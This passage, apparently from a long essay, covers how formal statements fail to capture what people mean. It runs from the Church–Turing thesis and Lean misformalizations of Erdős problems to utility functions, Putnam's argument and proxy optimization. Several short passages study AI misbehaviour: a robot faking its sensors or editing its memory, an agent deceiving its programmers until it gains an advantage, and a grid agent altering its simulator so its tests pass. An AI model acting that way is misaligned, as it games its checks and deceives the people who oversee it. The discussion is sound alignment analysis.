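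The two judgments are modest, though, because neither requires an exact definition of validity. We only have to recognize that a few rules are safe and that a counterexample shows an argument to be invalid. Logicians who disagree about enormous collections can agree about both.

A less modest judgment comes before step 1. Consider "The cup contains water, so it contains H₂O." If water is H₂O, the premise cannot be true without the conclusion. But the argument isn't valid in virtue of its form, because we may reinterpret "water" to mean wine. Peter Smith doubts that the everyday idea of a good inference settles whether this one counts. People had to refine that idea in one of several possible directions before Kreisel's steps could apply to it, and Smith criticizes the philosopher Hartry Field for writing as though Kreisel's argument captured the unrefined idea. *Squeezing arguments and the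 plurality of informal notions* raises the related objection that such arguments do not capture any single informal notion of validity. So Kreisel's argument shows that the formula matches a notion people had already refined, and somebody who wanted a different notion could still make Strawson's complaint that the subject had changed.

### The Church–Turing thesis

A function on the whole numbers is effectively calculable if a person with unlimited time and paper could work out its values by following fixed rules, without ingenuity. In 1936 Alonzo Church proposed that these are exactly the recursive functions, which Kurt Gödel had defined a few years earlier. Alan Turing proposed that they are the functions his imaginary machines can compute, which turned out to be the same class. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no effectively calculable function lies outside this class. We need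 the thesis to infer that no method can solve the halting problem from the fact that no Turing machine can.

Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, review three kinds of evidence for Church's thesis. The first is that nobody has found a counterexample. This evidence is weak, because people thought the primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, included every calculable function until Wilhelm Ackermann found one that wasn't primitive recursive in 1928.

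The second is that many definitions that look quite different cover the same functions. Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since all the definitions might omit the same thing.

The third is Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited number at once, and be in only finitely many states of mind. Dershowitz and Gurevich consider this by far the strongest evidence, though they find some details debatable, including the limit on states of mind.

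Stephen Kleene, who first called the claim a thesis, thought nobody could prove it because calculability is a vague intuitive notion. Peter Smith replies that mathematicians prove things about this notion all the time. For example, if we list the primitive recursive functions of one number as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, then g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list. But a person could calculate g(n) by going through the list as far as fₙ, working out fₙ(n) and adding 1. So some calculable functions are not primitive recursive, and textbooks rightly call this a theorem.

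Smith is right that a proof can reach a conclusion about an informal notion. But this proof needs the premise that a person could calculate g, which we accept because we know what calculating is. That premise plays the same role as "W places fresh coffee above hot water" in a proof about Alice, except that anybody can check the premise about g.

Dershowitz and Gurevich derive the thesis from four postulates. In outline:

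1. An algorithm goes through a sequence of states, one step at a time.
2. Each state is a mathematical structure, and it makes no difference which particular objects the structure is made of.
3. A fixed, finite description governs every step.
4. At the start, the algorithm has only operations that are undeniably computable.

They prove that any function on numbers is recursive if its calculation satisfies four short postulates. Anyone who rejects Church's thesis must now reject one of these postulates, which are easier to argue about than the whole idea of calculation. People still have to judge whether every effective calculation satisfies them. Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, also claims that the thesis has an informal proof, and calls this a minority view.

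In both cases, only a few short claims remained non-formal, and generations of logicians have been able to examine them. Theorems established the rest. The non-formal claims are still needed, but there is little reason to worry about them.

The coffee robot example shows why this is hard to repeat. We can easily find two bounds on what Alice wants. A fresh cup of her usual coffee in her hand, with nothing else in the house disturbed, is certainly good enough, and some drinkable coffee is certainly necessary. But no theorem proves these conditions equivalent. Reheated dregs meet the second but not the first, and so does good coffee served beside a broken laptop. A designer could aim only for the stricter condition, but then the robot would pass up many outcomes that Alice would have been happy with.

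### Machine proofs of unintended statements

Most formal definitions get much less attention than those of validity or calculability. Mathematicians now write thousands of statements in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains definitions that a community of users has reviewed. The checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people have to check whether that statement expresses the intended question.

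AI systems that search for Lean proofs have made this second comparison more urgent. Many of them work on problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that somebody who knew the problem first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Bloom confirmed it, but noted that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one, apparently without addressing the harder original. Erdős had omitted a condition in two of his three papers on the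 problem, and without it the answer follows from a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem. The proof was correct and the formula matched the text, but the text may not have been what Erdős meant.

Problem 728 is simple enough to check by hand. Write n! for the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. In an early Lean version, the problem asked whether, for all positive numbers ε and C, there are positive whole numbers a, b and n that meet three conditions:

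- a and b are both greater than εn;
- a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!;
- a + b is greater than n + C log n.

If a and b both equal n, then a + b − n is also n, so both products in the second condition are n! × n! and one divides the other. The third condition becomes n > C log n, which is true for every large enough n. This trivial solution answers the question for every ε below 1. The corrected version considers only small ε and lets a + b exceed n by at most a small multiple of log n. For large n, this excludes the trivial solution, where a + b exceeds n by n.

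*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how the problem was settled. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle. The website's wording of the problem was vague at the time, so nobody could be sure that the proof addressed the intended version. Two days later, Aristotle produced another proof, building on an answer from GPT-5.2 Pro, and people came to regard the problem as solved.

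*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind finding that only 6.5 percent of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and suggests that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. It does so only partly, because Lean would reject the faulty proofs but accept a correct proof of a statement that differs from the intended problem.

The failures also help people find out what they meant. Problem 978 is whether a polynomial f of a certain kind has infinitely many values f(n) that are "(k−2)-power-free", meaning not divisible by any prime raised to the power k−2. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed more conditions. One is that no prime raised to that power divides every value of f, since otherwise the answer is obviously no. Erdős would surely have accepted this condition if somebody had mentioned it.

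### How often experts misstate theorems

Google DeepMind maintains, with outside contributors, a public repository of mathematical statements written in Lean, including Erdős problems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the repository's 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, and classifies 291 misstatements that contributors have fixed.

In 252 of these (87 percent), the original text was accurate and explicit, but the translation was wrong. For example, one Lean definition of a polynomial with only odd coefficients required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But Lean gives x² + 3x + 1 a coefficient of 0 for x³ and all higher powers, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. In another 23 cases the text left out a convention that experts take for granted, and in 16 the text itself was wrong. Most of the errors came from not noticing what a formula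 implied, and only a few came from unclear intent.

People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the repository, but a later audit of 100 randomly chosen statements, none of them open conjectures, still found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven were harmless variants of about the same difficulty or harder. Four were impossible to prove, which wastes effort but doesn't lead anyone to believe something false. The remaining three weakened the intended claim. These are the dangerous ones, because a machine could prove the weaker version and people could credit it with proving the intended one.

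Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, took more care still. Over ten months, experienced Lean users wrote out by hand the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal and reviewed each in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol look for errors, and checked what the models found:

| Result of the AI audit | Theorems |
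|---|---|
| No significant problem | 32 |
| Mistake in the Lean statement | 11 |
| Missing assumption in the published theorem | 7 |

More than a fifth of the statements thus contained a mistake that expert review had missed. The seven missing assumptions were nearly all trivial. For example, one published theorem says that a positive quantity is at most a multiple of log ℓ, which is false when ℓ is 1 because log ℓ is then 0. The mathematicians who wrote it surely had larger values in mind, and human readers easily supplied the condition.

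Most of these were also easy cases. Browning and colleagues sorted 207 papers into five classes by how hard the main theorem would be to state in Lean, and 36 of their 50 came from the easiest class. Mathlib still lacks the definitions that many of the others need.

On the other hand, nobody had reported another misstatement by early October 2026, even though AI systems had by then proved 40 of the 50 theorems. If one of those statements had been trivially true or false by accident, a prover might well have exposed it. Several different kinds of checking may therefore have removed nearly all the errors, although the statements had been public for less than two months. *OEIS Open* (2026) also reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved in an earlier project and found no misstatements, but it warns that some of the conjectures in its own, newer collection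 are probably wrong.

Errors in popular benchmarks can go uncorrected for years. Researchers have long used miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, to measure how well AI systems prove theorems. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the Lean and English versions disagreed for more than half the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, including 16 that were impossible to prove. Many of the others were too easy, some because they contained the answer that contestants had to find for themselves.

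One safeguard is to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof. In 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, and others confirmed both with formal proofs of statements already in the Formal Conjectures repository. Nobody could have adjusted those statements to fit the proofs, so they had much of the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for.

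OpenAI also used the repository's statement when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official text of a prize problem. It concerns fluids under an external force, so someone who wanted to know what happens without one still has no answer, even though the formula matches the official text.

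### AI systems as translators and judges

AI systems increasingly write formal statements as well as proofs, and other AI systems often grade them. Ospanov and colleagues tested Herald, a model that translates English mathematics into Lean, with up to 128 attempts per problem. An automated judge translated each Lean statement back into English and used a language model to check whether the meaning had changed. The judge accepted 97.5 percent of the translations on a benchmark's test problems, while human experts accepted 62.7 percent. For a second translator, Kimina, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent.

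With a single attempt per problem, however, the automated judge was stricter than the humans, accepting 49.6 percent of Herald's translations while the humans accepted 55.3 percent. Selection probably explains the reversal. Given 128 attempts, the procedure can keep trying until a translation passes, and sometimes the one that passes is wrong. A judge that is fairly reliable on ordinary translations can thus become unreliable when a system searches for translations it will accept.

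Errors add up when a translator and a prover work together. Earlier research reported about 97 percent accuracy for the best translator and 69 percent for the best prover on miniF2F. If their failures were independent, together they should have solved about 67 percent of the problems. When Ospanov and colleagues started from the English text and gave no credit for proofs of oversimplified versions, the best combination solved about 36 percent. One reason is that faithful translations were often harder to prove than the simplified statements in the benchmark.

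Machine-written statements often fail in the same way as human ones. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), 25 of the 31 faulty statements analyzed expressed a plausible idea but left out a necessary condition or some other detail.

The standard people use to judge faithfulness also varies. *Fyan* (2026) describes a recheck of 300 Lean statements already labeled for whether they matched their English source. The researchers applied a single explicit criterion, that a statement may differ from the text only by conversions a reader can see at a glance, and 56 of the labels changed. Somebody has to choose how strict "faithful" should be, and the error rate depends on that choice.

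### Specifications for software

Programmers face the same problem when they specify what a program should do. Suppose we want a program to sort a list of whole numbers, and we write that no item in the output may be smaller than the item before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. We forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

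We might add that every number in the input must appear in the output, and vice versa. Given the list 3, 1, 3, a program may then return 1, 3, because 1 and 3 each appear in both lists. The correct condition is that each number appears equally often in both lists.

With this condition, we can prove that the specification is complete for whole numbers. The smallest item has to come first, the next smallest second, and so on, so only one output is possible. The proof closes the gap much as step 3 does in Kreisel's argument. If we sort people by age instead, two people aged 30 could come in either order. Whether they should keep their original order depends on what the list is for.

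Errors in specifications have also reached real software that had been proved correct. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which run across several networked computers, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose because the proofs made false assumptions about unverified code that the verified code interacted with, so they were closer to the gaps that Fetzer and *The Limits of Correctness* had described than to failures of the adequacy claim. A few were errors in the specifications.

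AI systems that write code make specifications more important, because people often accept the code without reading it. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that appeared twice. Lahiri proposes that AI systems turn such requests into specifications that a program can check, but he warns that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

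He suggests two measures that reduce the user's work. Both use a set of tests, each pairing an input with a correct output. A specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a program replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and counts what fraction the specification rejects.

We can try this on the sorting example, where the correct output for the input 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3. We also test four wrong outputs: the unsorted list 3, 1, 3; the short list 1, 3; the list 1, 1, 3; and the empty list. All three versions of the specification are sound on this test. The first rejects only the unsorted list, so its completeness is one in four. The second also rejects the empty list and scores two in four, and the third rejects all four.

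These measures can catch mistakes that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that the result contain no duplicates and that each of its elements appear in both lists. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the automated check found that an empty result always satisfies it, because it didn't require the result to include every common element. The corrected version still doesn't specify the order, so a user who cares about order would have to add that requirement.

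A high score still depends on somebody supplying correct outputs for the tests and wrong outputs that resemble mistakes programs really make. If we had used only unsorted lists as the wrong outputs for the sorting specification, the first version would have scored 100 percent.

Lahiri's claim about the user is right in that nobody else has the final say over what the user wants. But users can misread a formula, as the experts did, and are usually better at judging a concrete result. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, relies on this. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For example, it might ask whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2]. A user who says no has decided that the result should not contain repeats, without reading any code or logic.

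In a 2024 study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. In another 2024 study, specifications written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Both studies used models that are now old, and the first covered only small benchmark problems. With TiCoder, the user also never sees a question about a wrong assumption if all the candidate programs share it.

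## Utility functions that refer to the physical world

A sorting program's specification is about the numbers in the computer's memory. A robot that fetches coffee also has only numbers in its memory, but its goal is about coffee, so somebody has to decide which of those numbers represent coffee. A goal about the physical world therefore needs an interpretation, which assigns things in the world to the symbols in the formula. Goals about numbers mostly avoid this step, which is a large part of why goals about coffee or people are harder to state.

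### The forum question

In the forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, a reader of AI alignment research asked how a designer could give a system any chosen goal about the world, even a foolish one such as "1 if you have coffee, 0 otherwise". The poster understood how to do this for chess, Go or a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, because those goals concern formal systems, but considered five options for the coffee goal and found a problem with each.

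A designer could train the system by telling it after each attempt whether the person has coffee, but then nobody has specified the function in advance. An instruction in English works only if the system already turns English sentences into utility functions and maximizes them, and that goal is harder to formalize than coffee. An instruction in a formal language needs a formal definition of "I have coffee", which the designer doesn't have. A person who devoted their life single-mindedly to coffee would rely on an informal understanding of what having coffee is, so their example doesn't help the designer formalize it. The last option is to define coffee by the location and properties of atoms.

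Formal results about utility functions can bear on real AI even if nobody can specify such a function, though the poster concluded otherwise. A theorem about every function of a certain kind also covers functions nobody can write down, and some such theorems describe what happens when a system maximizes a slightly wrong goal. But the poster's question is a good one, and one person replied that most of the difficulty of alignment lies there.

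### Sensors, atoms and models

The easiest goal to write down refers only to the robot's own sensor readings. For example, a robot with a camera and a thermometer could score 1 when the thermometer reads more than 60 °C and an image classifier labels the picture "coffee". Everything in this definition is already a number. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, notes another advantage of such goals, that the set of possible readings stays the same however much the system learns about the world. AIXI has a goal of this kind.

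But the readings could be the same if someone taped a photograph of coffee over the lens and put the thermometer in hot water. A function of the readings alone must give both situations the same score, however carefully the designer chooses it. If faking the readings is easier than making coffee, the robot will fake them. AIXI's incentive to take over its reward signal is the same problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that punishing an agent for trying this would only give it a reason to deceive its programmers until it gained a decisive advantage.

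Extra sensors rule out some of these tricks, and simple machines cannot perform any of them. A vending machine that stops pouring when a gauge reads "full" has a goal defined by a sensor reading, but it cannot tamper with the gauge.

The function could instead take the physical state of the room as its input. A 200 ml cup holds about 7 × 10²⁴ molecules, nearly all of them water, and the formula would have to distinguish the arrangements that are coffee from those that are tea or broth. The forum poster compares this to recognizing cats by formally defining them in terms of pixels. Nobody would attempt that, and anyone who knew how to write such a definition would not need the AI.

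"Having" coffee is even harder to define this way than coffee. A stranger's cup in a café may contain the same arrangement of molecules as Alice's cup and even be closer to her, but she doesn't have it. Whether she has it depends on who paid and what people in cafés allow one another to do. These facts may well depend on atoms in the end, so a correct formula may exist, but somebody would have to recognize it as correct.

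A designer would probably define the utility function in terms of objects in the system's model of the world. The model might contain a variable called COFFEE_NEAR_ALICE, and the function could score 1 when that variable is 1. A designer who built the model by hand knows what the variable is for. The name has no effect on the computation, so the system would behave identically if the variable were called X17.

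Hand-built models have limits, though. As de Blanc says, an agent with a fixed model is not very powerful, and programmers may not be able to understand a model the agent has learned from experience. The variables in a learned model have no names, so somebody has to find the one that stands for coffee, if there is one, and then judge whether it also responds to dishwater.

The designer also has to choose carefully what the robot predicts. A robot that uses its present model to predict which actions will put coffee near Alice will try to bring her coffee. But if it predicts which actions will set the variable to 1, it may find that it can edit its own memory, which leads to the same problem as with the robot and the photograph.

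### When the model changes

Even if a designer finds the right variable, the system may later replace the model that contains it. Suppose a system's goal is to make diamond, and its model of physics consists of indivisible atoms of various kinds, including carbon. Its utility function counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then learns that an atom has a nucleus made of protons and neutrons, so its new model contains no indivisible atoms. If it applies the old definition literally, no possible world contains diamond, and all its actions score the same.

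The system could redefine "carbon" as any atom with six protons, which is the obvious repair, or as any atom with six protons and six neutrons. Both definitions would fit nearly everything it had observed before, because the old physics identified carbon partly by its weight and nearly 99 percent of natural carbon atoms have exactly six neutrons.

A jeweller would want "diamond" to include carbon of any isotope. Physicists who build magnetic sensors from diamond often want only carbon-12, because the heavier carbon-13 nuclei disturb the measurements. Before anyone knew about nuclei, no one would have had a reason to specify which meaning they intended.

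Soares and Fallenstein call the general problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the kinds of things that a model contains. They also use diamond as their example, and point out that locating atoms in a program that models quantum physics is very different from locating them in one that models atomic physics. De Blanc describes an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent learned classical physics, so it defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics.

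De Blanc proposes a formal way to carry a goal over from an old model of the world to a new one. He keeps the old utility function U and looks for a map φ that takes each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of s is then the expected value of U under φ(s). To choose φ, he also introduces a map in the opposite direction, so that an agent can translate a state into the other model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The best pair of maps is the one for which these predictions, including those of sensor readings, come closest to predictions made without translation.

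He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five locations. In the best of ten runs, a simple search found a map that matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It matched the second location to the old second and the fourth to the old third, and it split the middle one almost equally between those two. The translated goal scores 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, which is what most people would expect. (De Blanc admits that, at a stretch, one might prefer the fourth location, because the corridor turned out to be longer than the agent believed.)

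Now suppose the original goal was to stand in the second location from the left. The same map gives the new second location a score of 1 and the middle one about 0.5. Whether the middle should get that score depends on why the agent was wanted in the second location. If the reason was a coffee machine one step from the left-hand wall, the middle should score 0. But if the aim was to be a third of the way along the corridor, the target now lies between the second location and the middle, so a partial score is reasonable. Both goals specified the same place in the four-location corridor, so they had the same utility function.

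A formal map can therefore preserve predictions about actions and sensor readings, and that is often enough. But when two features that used to occur together no longer do, somebody has to judge which of them people cared about. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

His maps also depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. This is reasonable because labels don't affect predictions, but it can leave more than one map tied for best. For example, suppose there are two rooms, one with coffee and one with tea, that look the same to the agent's sensors, and the agent's only action takes it from either room to the other. If the agent replaces its model with another model of the same rooms, it can match coffee with coffee or coffee with tea, and both maps preserve every prediction.

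### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that this kind of tie affects every formal theory, because knowing which of a theory's sentences are true does not determine what its words refer to.

Take a tiny world that contains Alice, a cup of coffee and a mug of dishwater. A theory of this world has the names Alice, K and D, and four sentences:

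- Brewed(K)
- not Brewed(D)
- Likes(Alice, K)
- not Likes(Alice, D)

Under the intended interpretation, all four are true. Now swap the coffee and the dishwater throughout:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice | Alice |
| K | the coffee | the dishwater |
| D | the dishwater | the coffee |
| Brewed | applies to the coffee only | applies to the dishwater only |
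| Likes | relates Alice to the coffee only | relates Alice to the dishwater only |

All four sentences are still true, because K now names the dishwater and "Brewed" now applies to it. The same reinterpretation works for any theory. A permutation is a rule h that exchanges the objects in the world among themselves. If each name that referred to x now refers to h(x), and each predicate that applied to x now applies to h(x), every sentence keeps its truth value. This includes sentences with "all" and "some", because the collection of objects has not changed.

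Adding more sentences doesn't help. If we add "K contains caffeine", the permutation reinterprets "contains" and "caffeine" too. Putnam reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, yet the sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as before.

The mathematics of a utility function that scores 1 when Alice has K therefore does not determine whether K means coffee or dishwater. This generalizes the point about the symbol W, which could stand for Alice's ranking or Bob's without affecting a proof.

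In "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), David Lewis agreed that many interpretations make a theory true but denied that they are equally good. Some groups of things belong together by nature, as samples of gold do, while others are arbitrary. According to Lewis, words refer to the more natural candidates, as far as this fits what people say with them. In a world with millions of cups, the swapped meaning of "coffee" would be all the coffee except this cup, plus one mug of dishwater, which is a much worse candidate than coffee. Putnam's side can answer that "natural" is one more word to reinterpret. But Lewis claimed that the naturalness of the things themselves helps determine what words refer to, whether or not the theory contains a word for it.

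If Lewis is right, the designer of a diamond maker benefits more than the designer of a coffee robot. Carbon is about as natural a category as there is, although the choice between the two readings of "carbon" shows that natural candidates can also compete. "Coffee that Alice has" is a category people made for their own purposes, and nature doesn't mark its boundaries. (Whether AI systems tend to learn the same categories as people is partly an empirical question.)

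Another reply appeals to causes. Coffee in front of the robot changes its sensor readings, and those readings change the value of a variable in its model. Dishwater does not have this effect if the robot has a sensor that responds to the smell of coffee. A physical process connects the variable to coffee, and swapping the meanings of words doesn't change that process. The same sensor would also distinguish between the two rooms. Putnam also answered this reply, arguing that "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other word. The response is the same as Lewis's: causation itself connects the variable to coffee, and the theory doesn't need to contain the word.

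The causal reply seems correct but incomplete. It explains why nobody expects Putnam's argument to make a robot confuse coffee with dishwater, since a robot acts through its sensors and motors, whatever we say its symbols mean. But the variable responds to a whole chain of causes: the coffee, vapour in the air, a current in the sensor and a signal in a cable. An artificial coffee scent would set off the same later links. The causal connection alone does not settle which of these the goal is about, so somebody who knows why Alice wants the robot has to specify that it is the coffee.

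### Omitted goods

Even if someone has settled the interpretation, so that the function refers to coffee and not to photographs or scents, it may still leave out other things people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzed this case mathematically. In its model, a state of the world has several attributes, and people's utility increases with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot maximizes a proxy, a function that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

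To see what happens, give a robot £100 a month to spend on coffee and heating. Let c be the amount it spends on coffee and h the amount it spends on heating, and suppose that Alice's utility is √c + √h, so each extra pound on either good is worth a little less to her than the one before. The robot's function mentions only coffee. It starts from the £20 that Alice used to spend and moves more and more money over:

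| Coffee | Heating | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | £80 | 13.4 |
| £50 | £50 | 14.1 |
| £80 | £20 | 13.4 |
| £100 | £0 | 10.0 |

At first the robot helps, because Alice had been spending too little on coffee. Past the halfway point it makes her worse off, and it eventually leaves her with no heating. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

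Alice's loss in this example is limited, because spending on heating cannot fall below zero. Their main theorem is about unlimited losses and needs two conditions. The first is that, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing any proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually lowers utility without limit.

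Borrowing could meet both conditions. Suppose the second good is Alice's savings and the robot can take out unlimited loans in her name to buy coffee. If each extra pound of debt hurts her at least as much as the last, while the benefit of each extra unit of coffee shrinks towards zero, her utility can fall without limit.

The same paper shows that a proxy that leaves out some attributes does no harm if the robot must keep those attributes exactly as it found them and the proxy otherwise matches people's utility. For example, with heating fixed at £80, the robot could spend any extra money on coffee, and every gain in the proxy would be a real gain for Alice. But this requires a way to hold constant attributes that nobody has listed.

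Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy. Alice could let the robot maximize coffee until the split reaches £50 each and then stop it. This works if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and does not interfere with her control over it. If the robot could be wasteful, it might destroy a great deal of heating for a tiny gain in coffee, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Alice also needs judgment, again, to notice when more coffee is no longer worth the lost heating.

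### Proxies that include everything

A careful designer might list every attribute people care about and get only their relative importance wrong. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that the earlier model considers only proxies with missing attributes. The paper extends the model to proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off differently than people do.

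Such a proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to utility of η or less if and only if people's utility is η or less somewhere on the frontier. In the budget example, the frontier consists of all the ways to spend the full £100. Alice's utility is lowest at the frontier's two ends, where it is 10, so a proxy that values both goods might lower her utility to 10, but never below.

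How close Alice's utility falls to 10 depends on the proxy's form as well as its weights. If the robot maximizes 2√c + √h, which gives coffee twice the importance it should have, it spends £80 on coffee and £20 on heating. Alice's utility is then 13.4, only 5 percent below the best possible. If the robot maximizes 1.01c + h, it spends all £100 on coffee, because each pound spent on coffee scores slightly more than a pound spent on heating, however much coffee there already is. Alice's utility is then 29 percent below the best possible. The designer of the second proxy had the weights nearly right but didn't account for Alice benefiting less from each additional pound spent on the same good.

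### When small errors matter

Whether a slightly wrong function is dangerous depends on what "slightly" means. If the function's error is at most δ for every outcome, the damage is limited. Let A be the best action and B the action the system chooses because it scores highest on the faulty function. The faulty function underrates A by at most δ and overrates B by at most δ, so B is worse than A by at most 2δ. For example, if utility runs from 0 to 1 and the function is never wrong by more than 0.01, the chosen action is at most 0.02 worse than the best one.

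*FR-LUX* (2025), a paper about managing investment portfolios, proves a version for decisions over time, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. The loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 2, out of a possible total of 100 if the system can earn up to 1 at each step.

A utility function that is exactly right for nearly every outcome can still lead a system to choose the worst one. Cross and colleagues imagine a system that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. If the system's function agrees on the first three but gives the crash a score of 1, the system will choose the crash. One such error is enough as long as people don't rate any outcome as perfect. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a function could be right for 99.9999 percent of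 them and still make the system cause a crash. Cross and colleagues also prove that, for worlds that vary continuously, requiring a function to be accurate for most states is never strict enough, because a function that is almost exactly right almost everywhere may still give a very high score to a tiny region around the worst possible state.

These proofs show that bad functions exist, but Cross and colleagues say they do not show how likely training is to produce one. They call the function with the spike unnatural and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. But to use the guarantee for small errors, a designer has to know that there is no spike anywhere, including among outcomes nobody has thought of, which is a demanding adequacy claim.

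Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models the proxy score as the true value plus a random error and considers only options with very high proxy scores. If the value and the error both follow bell curves and the value varies more, choosing higher proxy scores keeps raising the true value. If the two are also independent and the value has four times the variance of the error, about four fifths of a very high score comes from the true value.

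In their other example, errors are occasionally enormous and tend to be larger when the true value is small. A very high score is then nearly always due to an error, and the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. An error that looks harmless among ordinary outcomes may therefore dominate the scores of extreme outcomes, which are the ones a capable system looks for.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a function must contain to be safe. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers can patch any fault they identify,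 but there may be too many possible faults to list. An untrained agent acting at random would probably do little damage, because causing a blackout this way takes skill.

Their theorem gives a minimum number of bits. In a simplified version, each outcome is safe with probability q and attainable with probability p. For the system to reach a safe outcome with probability t, its function must contain at least

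(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about which outcomes are safe. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the function has to cover many alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues believe the requirement is prohibitive in practice, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes. They reach this figure by supposing that it takes terabytes to specify a single safe outcome. But the formula depends on how much information it takes to find any safe outcome, which is small unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. For example, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and we want safety half the time, the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte.

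They also assume that learning about one outcome gives no information about any other, but people's preferences about similar outcomes are related. If Alice rejects a mug of dishwater, she will almost certainly reject a bowl of it. A second theorem covers a system that generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they argue that the requirement could still be huge. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work. They also prove that a function with little information can still be useful if something limits how hard the system optimizes it.

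Small errors can also be serious when a utility function rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for each cup of coffee it serves and, by mistake, 5 points for every minute it stands beside a full coffee machine. If it can serve only one cup every 200 minutes, serving earns about half a point a minute, so a robot that maximizes its average score will stay beside the machine and never serve anyone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple example in which reaching the final goal commits the agent to a long wait.

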